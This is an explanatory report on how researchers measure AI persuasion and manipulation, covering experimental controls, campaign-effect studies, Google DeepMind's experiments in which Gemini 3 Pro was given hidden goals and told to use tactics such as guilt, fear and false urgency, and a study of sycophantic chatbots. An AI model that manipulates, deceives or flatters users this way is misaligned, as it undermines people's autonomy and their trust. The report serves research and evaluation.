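# Social science methods for measuring AI persuasion and manipulation

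## What persuasion experiments are and who runs them

A persuasion experiment measures how far a message or a conversation changes what people think or do. Researchers have run such experiments since at least the 1950s, on speeches, leaflets, television advertisements and doorstep visits. In newer experiments, the persuader is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Universities, AI developers and governments now run these studies. In one large study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues.

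### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a tax on sugary drinks. It recruits 1,000 adults online and asks each how much they agree with the tax, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The answer measures an attitude, which is how much a person favours or opposes something.

A computer then does the equivalent of tossing a coin for each participant. Half of them spend ten minutes chatting with a model that has instructions to argue for the tax. The other half spend ten minutes chatting with the same model about holidays. That second chat is the control condition: what the comparison group gets instead of the persuasion. Afterwards everyone rates the tax again. Here are some invented results:

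| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading AI (500 people) | 48 | 58 | +10 |
| Control chat (500 people) | 48 | 50 | +2 |

The control group rose by 2 points without any persuasion, perhaps because people thought the question over or a story about diabetes was in the news that day. Whatever the cause, it presumably affected the treatment group too, so the treatment group's 10-point rise overstates the effect of persuasion. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' final averages: 58 − 50 = 8 points on the 0–100 scale.

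The sum uses only the final ratings, but researchers also collect first ratings, mostly to make the estimate more precise. Suppose people's views on the tax have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30 points. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data, runs from 4.3 to 11.7. Most of the spread in views existed before the chat. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first narrows the interval to about 5.8 to 10.2.

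The coin toss is the most important part of the design. If the team had let people choose their chat, the 500 who opted to discuss the tax might have started at 60 and finished at 66, while the 500 who preferred holidays started at 36 and finished at 38. The final gap would be 28 points, but 24 of those points would have been there at the start. Subtracting them leaves 4, but even that figure is unreliable, because people who volunteer to hear a case may be unusually ready to accept it. A coin toss is unrelated to anyone's age, party or open-mindedness, so the two groups start out differing only by chance, and those differences tend to shrink as the groups grow.

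An average effect of 8 points also doesn't show how much each participant moved. Every participant might have moved by 8 points, or one in ten might have moved by 80 while the rest didn't move at all. Nor does it mean that 8% of people changed sides, which researchers have to count separately.

Real studies follow this plan closely. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate one of ten policy stances, then paired them at random with a human or an AI persuader. They talked by text for a median of 14 minutes, and the participants then rated the stance again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Elite competitive debaters, with weeks of notice and cash bonuses, moved people 8.3 points on the 0–100 scale relative to the control group, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. Among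 people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

In this report, persuasion means any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. Some definitions require the attempt to succeed. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, for example, describes persuasion as the process of altering someone's belief, position or opinion. Defining persuasion as an attempt is more useful for measurement, because a sound experiment may find that the attempt had no effect. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or undermining a person's reasoning. The drinks-tax experiment could not distinguish manipulation from other persuasion.

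Researchers can also record a behavioural outcome, something the participant does, such as signing a petition or giving money. They calculate the treatment effect in the same way. If 30% of the AI group and 22% of the control group sign, the effect is a difference of 8 percentage points in the share of people who sign. Researchers cannot assume that the two kinds of outcome change together. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites research from other fields in which they did not.

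### What each discipline brings

Social psychologists bring theories of why people change their minds and long experience in measuring attitudes. Their theories are a good source of hypotheses about AI persuasion, but they don't yet predict its effects reliably. One family of theories holds that a message works better when it fits the listener, and another that it works better when the listener thinks the argument through. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues, a team of political scientists and computer scientists, had language models try both approaches. Neither was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models one of eight strategies, several of them from this literature. The most effective was the information prompt, an instruction to supply plenty of facts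 and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which restates an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the bare instruction.

Political scientists contribute field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts a random selection of voters and researchers compare them with voters it did not contact. They also often test whether a new tool works better than the tools campaigns already have. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) combines both in one experiment. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a human advocate argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition. Others debated the policy with a chatbot, and a placebo group watched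 something unrelated to politics. Relative to the placebo, the video raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

People who study influence operations, the organised and usually covert efforts to shape a public's opinions, look at what propagandists actually do and who sees it. Survey experiments don't measure this reach, because they pay participants to read what the chatbot writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind several of the largest experiments, wrote in *How do AI models persuade?* in December 2025 that there was little evidence of anyone using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. By June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues were citing reports of political campaigns and covert operations holding two-way AI conversations with the public. Such reports are evidence that AI is used this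 way, but they don't establish whether it changed anybody's mind.

Machine-learning researchers supply the AI persuader and vary its model, its prompt (written instructions) and its post-training (further training after a model has learned to produce text). For the 2025 study, the team trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one the second model scored highest. On open-source models, this increased the shift by 2.3 points on the 0–100 scale. Researchers can also use machine learning to analyse transcripts in bulk. The same team used GPT-4o together with professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims from the conversations. In a validation test, GPT-4o's claim counts correlated with the human counts at 0.87.

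The strongest studies combine these skills. AISI's partners on the 2025 experiments came from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. Teams with only one kind of training, including machine-learning teams, tend to miss problems that people with other training would catch.

### Why political scientists expected small effects

Campaigns spend enormous sums on persuasion, and political scientists have spent years finding that it barely works, at least on the choice between candidates in a general election. The bluntest statement is by Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They pooled the existing American field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, with these results:

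| Type of contact | Average effect on vote share (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

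The top row amounts to about one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Voters may throw the leaflets away, so Kalla and Broockman added nine studies of their own with an organisation whose canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps. The average effect was again zero.

Experiments on advertisements find slightly larger effects, as one would expect when researchers make sure that people watch the advertisements and then question them minutes later. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, repeated one experiment throughout the 2016 presidential campaign, showing people either current campaign advertisements or a car insurance commercial. Across 49 advertisements, 59 experiments and 34,000 people, the campaign advertisements improved ratings of the favoured candidate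 by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or roughly 1.2 points out of 100. They shifted vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers also looked for large effects on particular groups, such as independents or people in battleground states, and found very little sign of them.

The largest collection comes from campaigns' own tests. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers the complete archive of 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaign organisations ran through a testing company, Swayable, in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 advertisements on over 500,000 respondents. Because the archive is complete, campaigns could not leave out advertisements that failed. On a 0–100 scale of vote choice, the average advertisement had an effect of 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 in the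 2020 races below presidential level and 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. The true effects varied between advertisements, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points in 2018, after a correction in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, and of 0.5 and 0.3 in the two sets of 2020 races. Hewitt and colleagues expected the same advertisements to have much smaller effects in the real world, and they divide the survey effects by about 100 to estimate effects in the field.

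Kalla and Broockman attribute the small effects in general elections to voters having a party label to go by and having already heard both sides by the end of the campaign. Primaries and ballot measures lack the party label, which is consistent with their larger estimates in the table, although the interval for primaries includes zero. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) offers a related explanation based on information. In four survey experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential race, voters moved more when they knew less about the candidate, and messages with more informational content persuaded more. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) concluded in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that sizable persuasive effects seemed very unlikely in real elections.

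*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025), estimates that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, whereas chatbot experiments moved opinion on policy issues by ten points or more. Vargiu and Nai judged that AI persuasion operates on a different scale.

Part of that gap is real, but part of it comes from comparing different things. The tiny effects come mostly from studies of candidates. When Lin and colleagues had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, as Vargiu and Nai recount, it shifted preferences by 2 to 3 points out of 100. That is well above the 0.8 for presidential advertisements in 2020 and similar to the 2.3 for advertisements in 2018. The double-digit figures come from policy questions, on which many people hold their views less firmly. An ordinary human video can also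 shift those views substantially, as it did by 13.5 points in Chen and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, which used the same issue, participants and survey question for both, the chatbots' effect was about one and a half times the video's. That advantage is substantial, but far smaller than the more than tenfold one suggested by comparing chatbots on policy questions with advertisements for candidates.

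Some scholars still expect AI to have little effect on public opinion outside survey experiments. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that lasting, large-scale shifts in opinion will remain difficult to achieve even with AI widely used.

### Questions to ask of any study

When Lin and colleagues submitted their work to *Nature*, one referee called the persuasion "larger-than-expected". According to the *Peer Review File, Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the referees also wanted to know who had dropped out, whether people willing to chat with a bot are typical voters, and whether anyone had done anything differently afterwards. A fuller list, in roughly the order in which a team designing a study has to decide:

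1. Is the study about persuasion of any kind, or about manipulation in particular?
2. What does the comparison group get: nothing, a neutral chat, a leaflet, a human persuader?
3. Which issues does the AI argue about, and how firmly do people already hold views on them?
4. Do the survey questions capture the attitude, or something else, such as a wish to please the researcher?
5. Does anyone sign, give, buy or vote differently?
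6. How much of the effect remains a week or a month later?
7. Are there enough participants, did the team record its plans before seeing the data, and has anyone repeated the result?
8. Did participants consent, and did they learn afterwards which statements were false?
9. How large would the effect be among people whom nobody pays to pay attention?
10. Does the experiment resemble anything that real influence operations do?
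11. If a machine-learning team led the work, which of these questions did it skip?

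## Deciding whether to measure persuasion or manipulation

The drinks-tax chatbot's 8-point effect would look the same whether it came from good evidence about diabetes or from scaring people with made-up statistics. A team that cares about the difference has to plan to record how the chatbot argued as well as how much people changed their views.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Google DeepMind now bases its experiments on definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), which divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is a form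 of manipulation that plants a false belief, but a chatbot can also manipulate without stating anything false, for example by appealing to guilt.

The distinction between persuasion and manipulation comes from moral philosophy. Daniel Susser and colleagues described manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Blumenthal-Barby, writing on bioethics, distinguished two kinds of influence. One bypasses reason by working outside a person's awareness. The other counters reason by stirring up an emotion that the person notices but that pulls against their better judgement. Many philosophers object to manipulation even when it does no further harm. El-Sayed and colleagues follow Robert Noggle in holding that it is wrong in itself because it fails to respect a person's autonomy, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong.

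Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Michael Klenk has offered examples of manipulation that isn't, and El-Sayed and colleagues leave secrecy out of their definition. Emotional appeals cause more difficulty in practice than secrecy does. A doctor who tells a heavy smoker the odds of lung cancer is frightening the patient, but the fear is warranted, and a good decision should take it into account. For this reason, Google DeepMind's later definition of an appeal to fear requires the speaker to exaggerate or invent a danger, so anyone rating a transcript has to know how large the danger really is.

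Real conversations also mix the two kinds of persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

Researchers also have to choose which harm to look for. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm is a bad result, such as lost money or an injury. Either can occur without the other. For example, good evidence may persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal when they don't know the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. A coach may shame a client into a habit that adds years to the client's life. Whether the coach's conduct counts as harmful manipulation depends on the definition, and Google DeepMind's publications differ. The company's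 researchers count every manipulation as a process harm. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's public summary of their work, describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, which would exclude the coach.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure process and outcome separately. They ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three topics and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

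The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions of roughly equal size. Under explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning the participant over to a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its prompt told it not to deceive people or invent facts. The control group had no chatbot and read information cards, which also favoured one side. Everyone gave a view on a 0–100 scale before and after, then faced two requests, one for a commitment and one for money:

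| Subject | View | Commitment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one | Consult a financial adviser | Stake an extra bonus on the chosen split |
| Health | Which of two food supplements is better | Consult a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

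Akbulut and colleagues turned participants' views into two yes-or-no outcomes. Participants who started out disagreeing with the chatbot or the cards "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who started neutral or in agreement "strengthened" their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end, for instance from 60 to 80. These cut-offs discard a lot of information, because a 10-point move from 45 to 55 counts as a flip but a 40-point move from 5 to 45 counts as no change.

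The percentages below follow from the published counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Subject | Cards | AI, non-explicit | AI, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened view | Policy | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| | Finance | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| | Health | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Flipped view | Policy | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| | Finance | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
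| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Commitment | Policy | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| | Finance | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| | Health | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Money | Policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| | Finance | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The researchers report odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. In finance, 316 people under explicit steering strengthened their view and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. Among card readers, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. The odds ratio is therefore 4.76, but people under explicit steering were about three times as likely as card readers to strengthen their view (49% compared with 17%).

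Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance, less so in policy and least effective in health, where the non-explicit chatbot strengthened fewer views than the cards did. Much of that ranking depends on how the cards performed. The finance cards strengthened only 17% of views, against 58% for the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group. Finance ranks last by the share of people who strengthened their view after talking to the chatbot, though it still ranks first on flipped views. Participants also rated the health chatbot's knowledge at only 2.8 out of 5 under non-explicit steering, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. The researchers suspect that the model's safety training on medical topics made it stilted.

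Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons, while results in Britain and America differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to make a commitment or part with money, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. These differences are a good reason not to assume that a British result holds in India. But they don't show that the AI had more influence in one country than another, because the tests pool the people who talked to the AI with the people who read cards, and the policies and funds also differed between countries.

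### Counting manipulative cues

To measure process harm, the researchers counted eight manipulative cues in the model's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the participant, sowing doubt about the participant's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A language model judge, given written definitions and examples, read every reply in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the model had no instruction to manipulate.

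Those counts are rough. On clear-cut examples labelled by experts, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched lay raters only 57.3% of the time. When experts labelled a few of these harder replies, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement with lay raters was −0.05. People evidently disagree about what counts as manipulation in borderline cases, and a better model judge wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

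More cues did not reliably lead to more success. In the policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with a cue, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI conditions. Participants were less likely to move in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to move in those where the model maligned an out-group or sowed doubt about the participant's surroundings. These correlations are exploratory and uncorrected for the number of tests. Cause may also run the other way, since a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. Errors in counting cues would also tend to make any link between cues and outcomes look weaker.

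Manipulation may still work. In finance and health, explicit steering had a larger effect than non-explicit steering in three of eight comparisons, all three on views rather than actions. The biggest gap was in health, where 55% of participants flipped their views under explicit steering and 41% did under non-explicit steering. Akbulut and colleagues had checked the judge only on policy conversations, so they didn't count cues in finance or health, and it isn't known whether extra cues produced those gains.

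Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their experiments and real manipulation. They could not ethically cause serious harm, so they used small stakes as a proxy. They tested text conversations between one person and one model, but not personalised attacks on vulnerable people, companionship apps, or people using AI to write material for influence campaigns. King presents the method as a way to measure real-world manipulation, but adds that behaviour in the lab does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

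The study measures manipulation in the process but only persuasion in the outcome. The researchers call the outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a good argument may have persuaded the participant. The measure also counts changes that may do no damage. If the chatbot talks a nervous saver into the steadier fund, that counts towards outcome harm as much as talking one into the risky fund.

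### Two chatbots and their verdicts

One chatbot could change people's views a lot using only accurate facts, while another could fill its replies with appeals to guilt and false urgency and change nobody's mind.

| What the study measures | Accurate facts, people move | Manipulative cues, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| Change compared with a control group | High | None |
| Share of replies with manipulative cues | None | High |
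| Change that leaves people worse off | Depends on what they were persuaded to do | None |
| Harmful change caused by manipulation | None | None |

The information prompt, the most effective strategy in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, resembles the factual chatbot to the extent that its facts were correct. In a persuasion study, such a chatbot would score as the more powerful of the two, and its cue count would be zero. That count may understate the manipulation, because a chatbot can select only true facts that support one side and conceal that someone instructed it to argue for that side. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, yet none of their eight cues covers a hidden goal, which the model had in both AI conditions.

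Under the 2024 definition, an output is manipulative only if it is likely to influence people, so a chatbot whose tactics never work might not qualify. Akbulut and colleagues would still count these tactics as manipulative, partly because an attempt can wrong someone even if it fails, and partly because a developer can observe a model's tactics before release but not their consequences. Counting them also makes practical sense because tactics that fail on paid adults in a survey may succeed on someone lonely or ill.

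A team worried about one company or party swaying millions of people should measure total persuasion, honest or not, while a team worried about people's autonomy needs to examine the tactics the AI uses. To claim that manipulation in particular changed minds, the second team would have to randomise which participants face manipulative tactics, using two chatbots that argue the same side from the same facts and differ only in whether they use those tactics.

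### What laws and company policies count

European law focuses mainly on outcomes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI, and the ban has applied since February 2025. A 2023 draft, quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, covered subliminal and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The technique also had to lead to a decision the person "would not have otherwise taken", which nobody can judge without a comparison, and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues, writing in March 2026, say the final article keeps the condition of actual or likely significant harm. They say the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

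On that reading, neither imaginary chatbot clearly breaks the law. The factual one uses no banned technique, and the other has harmed nobody, although a regulator could argue that its tactics are likely to harm someone eventually. Researchers can't ethically test the legal standard directly, because they would have to cause the significant harm the law is meant to prevent.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. The threshold includes no figure for "substantially". Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April,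 keeps the threshold and still labels it exploratory. It was still the latest version on the company's website in late July 2026.

Google DeepMind has already had to judge a model somewhat like the ineffective chatbot. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models influenced people more than flashcards did on most measures, but a study with 610 British participants found no significant difference between the two models. Google DeepMind's framework focuses on outcome harms, so the company bases its judgment mainly on these effects, and it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. The same approach could flag the factual chatbot as a risk, because the test records any change of mind, whatever caused it.

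OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent document. The first version had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead rely on its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), on limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and on investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even listed persuasion among the framework's research categories, which are risks that need further study. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

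In August 2026, OpenAI announced further changes to the framework. Its reasons, given in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), concerned hacking and the control of its own models, not persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, lists biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the tracked categories. A researcher who finds that GPT-6.2 is unusually persuasive or manipulative therefore has no threshold in OpenAI's tracked categories to compare the result with.

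## Choosing what the AI is compared with

The drinks-tax chatbot had an effect of 8 points because the comparison group chatted about holidays. Suppose that group had read a leaflet in favour of the tax, and the leaflet had moved them by 5 points. The same chatbot, holding the same conversations, would then have had an effect of 3. A persuasion effect has no size until someone names the alternative, and the right alternative depends on what the team wants to know:

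| What the comparison group gets | What the team learns |
|---|---|
| No message | Whether a session with the AI changes views at all, for any reason |
| A neutral chat | Whether the AI's arguments change views, beyond the experience of chatting |
| Static text, such as a leaflet | Whether conversation adds anything to reading |
| A campaign advertisement | Whether a campaign would gain by switching to chatbots |
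| A chat with a lay person | Whether the AI persuades better than an ordinary member of the public |
| A chat with a paid expert | Whether it persuades better than the best people a campaign could hire |
| Whatever people would otherwise have been doing | What difference the AI makes to society |

A neutral chat is usually a better control than no message, because ten minutes with a friendly chatbot might make people more agreeable or more tired, whatever the subject. It is also a fairly stable baseline, so a developer can use it to compare this year's model with last year's. Leaflets and human persuaders vary much more, as Google DeepMind's information cards did.

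### What would have happened otherwise

In medicine, researchers often test a new drug against the treatment patients would otherwise get, because a drug that beats a sugar pill may still be worse than what doctors already prescribe. Ben Tappin's mid-2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* applies the same reasoning to AI. Tappin, who works at the London School of Economics and co-wrote both of the large studies led by Hackenburg, presents the point as one that people keep forgetting rather than a new one.

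One of his examples is a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. Participants discussed a real quarrel they had been in, some with a sycophantic chatbot and others with a chatbot that, in one of the experiments, was told to regard their behaviour as unacceptable. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot came away surer that they were in the right. This fairly measures the difference between the two chatbots, but it doesn't show that sycophantic AI does harm in ordinary life, where the alternative may be a loyal friend who flatters just as much.

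A control condition can also affect the outcome. In a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, the comparison group was on a waiting list for it. Waiting for treatment may make people feel worse, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it is.

Tappin accepts that no comparison is correct for every purpose, but he argues that studies of AI's effect on society should compare it with whatever people would have been doing otherwise. Without a chatbot, a political campaign might have emailed the same voters, shown them an advertisement or never reached them. On his reading of the research, recent chatbots have consistently large effects compared with no message and smaller ones compared with static text, while the evidence on video advertisements is mixed. He adds that far fewer people will sit through a ten-minute political chat than a 30-second advertisement. The honesty of chatbots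 should also be compared with that of the alternatives, because political advertisements are full of spin too.

Choosing a comparison is hard because researchers know little about what chatbots are replacing. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up the product for a while. Even good evidence would go out of date as more people take up chatbots. In the meantime, a team can use two comparison groups, one that has a neutral chat and one that receives the strongest method the likely persuader already uses.

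The EU's AI Act has the same gap. The final Article 5 keeps the draft's condition that the technique must lead to a decision people "would not have otherwise taken". As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor the official guidelines define "otherwise". He lists three possible meanings: no AI, a different version of the same AI, or the other information and people the user might have turned to.

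The measured effect of an AI can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose a chatbot uses false urgency to sell a ruinous loan, and 30 of every 100 customers take it.

| What "otherwise" means | Customers who would have taken the loan | Loans the chatbot caused |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with any AI | 5 | 25 |
| An honest version of the same chatbot | 12 | 18 |
| The pushy salesman whom the chatbot replaced | 30 | 0 |

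Comparison with an honest chatbot seems to fit the article's wording best, because the article bans techniques and only that comparison isolates them. A court might still choose a different comparison. The choice matters to companies because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover, and a company can break the rule without intending to. When Tappin wrote, he knew of no major enforcement case that had settled the question.

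### Human opponents, from crowd workers to champions

Researchers who compare AI with people have disagreed about which is more persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the existing comparisons and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model, the conversation design and the topic together accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies, though there were few studies.

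When researchers compare AI with human persuaders, the humans may not try very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025; also cited as Schoenegger et al.) therefore offered human persuaders a bonus for succeeding. Participants took a ten-question quiz while a persuader in a chat window pushed them towards one of two answers, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. They gave the answer the persuader wanted 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time with a human.

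Those percentages include many people who would have given the same answer anyway, so Liu and colleagues measured the effects against a third group, who took the quiz alone and got 70.2% of answers right. Compared with this group, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 reused the first study's results for human persuaders and found no significant overall difference between the AI and the humans.

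The persuaders in the quiz were still ordinary crowd workers competing for a small prize. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues set AI against several kinds of human opponent, some of them far more formidable. The AI side was a mix of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all using the information prompt. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The figures are points on the 0–100 agreement scale:

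| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 lay people selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The numbers in each row add up to about 12.9 points, which is the AI's effect compared with a neutral chat. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that AI is nearly three times as persuasive as people (12.9 against 4.7) or about one and a half times as persuasive (12.9 against 8.3).

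The random lay people earned £12 an hour, plus £10 if they finished in the top tenth. To find more talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round knockout tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of participants. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI and doubled their hourly pay. These finalists also competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. For each conversation, they earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effect as a share of the AI's, so someone with half the AI's effect would earn £7.50 per conversation.

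The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had the same prizes and bonuses, three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research. They also voted on which policy stances everyone would argue for, so the AI was playing on ground its opponents had picked. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare. (They also competed with AI to raise charity donations, which is a test of behaviour.)

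These groups differed in ability, pay, notice and practice. The tournament winners did 2.5 points better than the random lay people, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of ability from that of better pay or three hours of practice.

An average could also hide a few unusually persuasive people. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two studies, counting twice the debaters who took part in both. The highest was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9 in that analysis. The method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, which might conceal an exceptional persuader, so they repeated the analysis without this adjustment. Three estimates were then above the AI's at the nominal 5% significance level, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

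The humans worked under some handicaps. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and they did not know the people they were persuading. Debaters and canvassers also do most of their persuading aloud. The results are good evidence that AI beats experts in typed conversations between strangers, but a family doctor or a friend might do better.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

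To find out why the AI won, the team tried to narrow the gap from both sides, starting by coaching the humans. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

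After coaching, the debaters imitated the AI a little. Their messages grew 19% longer, and they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may not have made them more persuasive. In the version of the statistical model used for this comparison, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching (rather than the 4.6 in the table) and by 4.1 afterwards.

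In the first study, the AI answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers then added a second AI condition, with a delay of about 92 seconds and a target of 51 words per message. Models don't reliably write to a given length, so the team adjusted the requested length every day to bring the running average back to the target. For example, if the first quarter of the sample had averaged 63 words, the requested length for the rest would be (51 − 0.25 × 63) ÷ 0.75 = 47 words.

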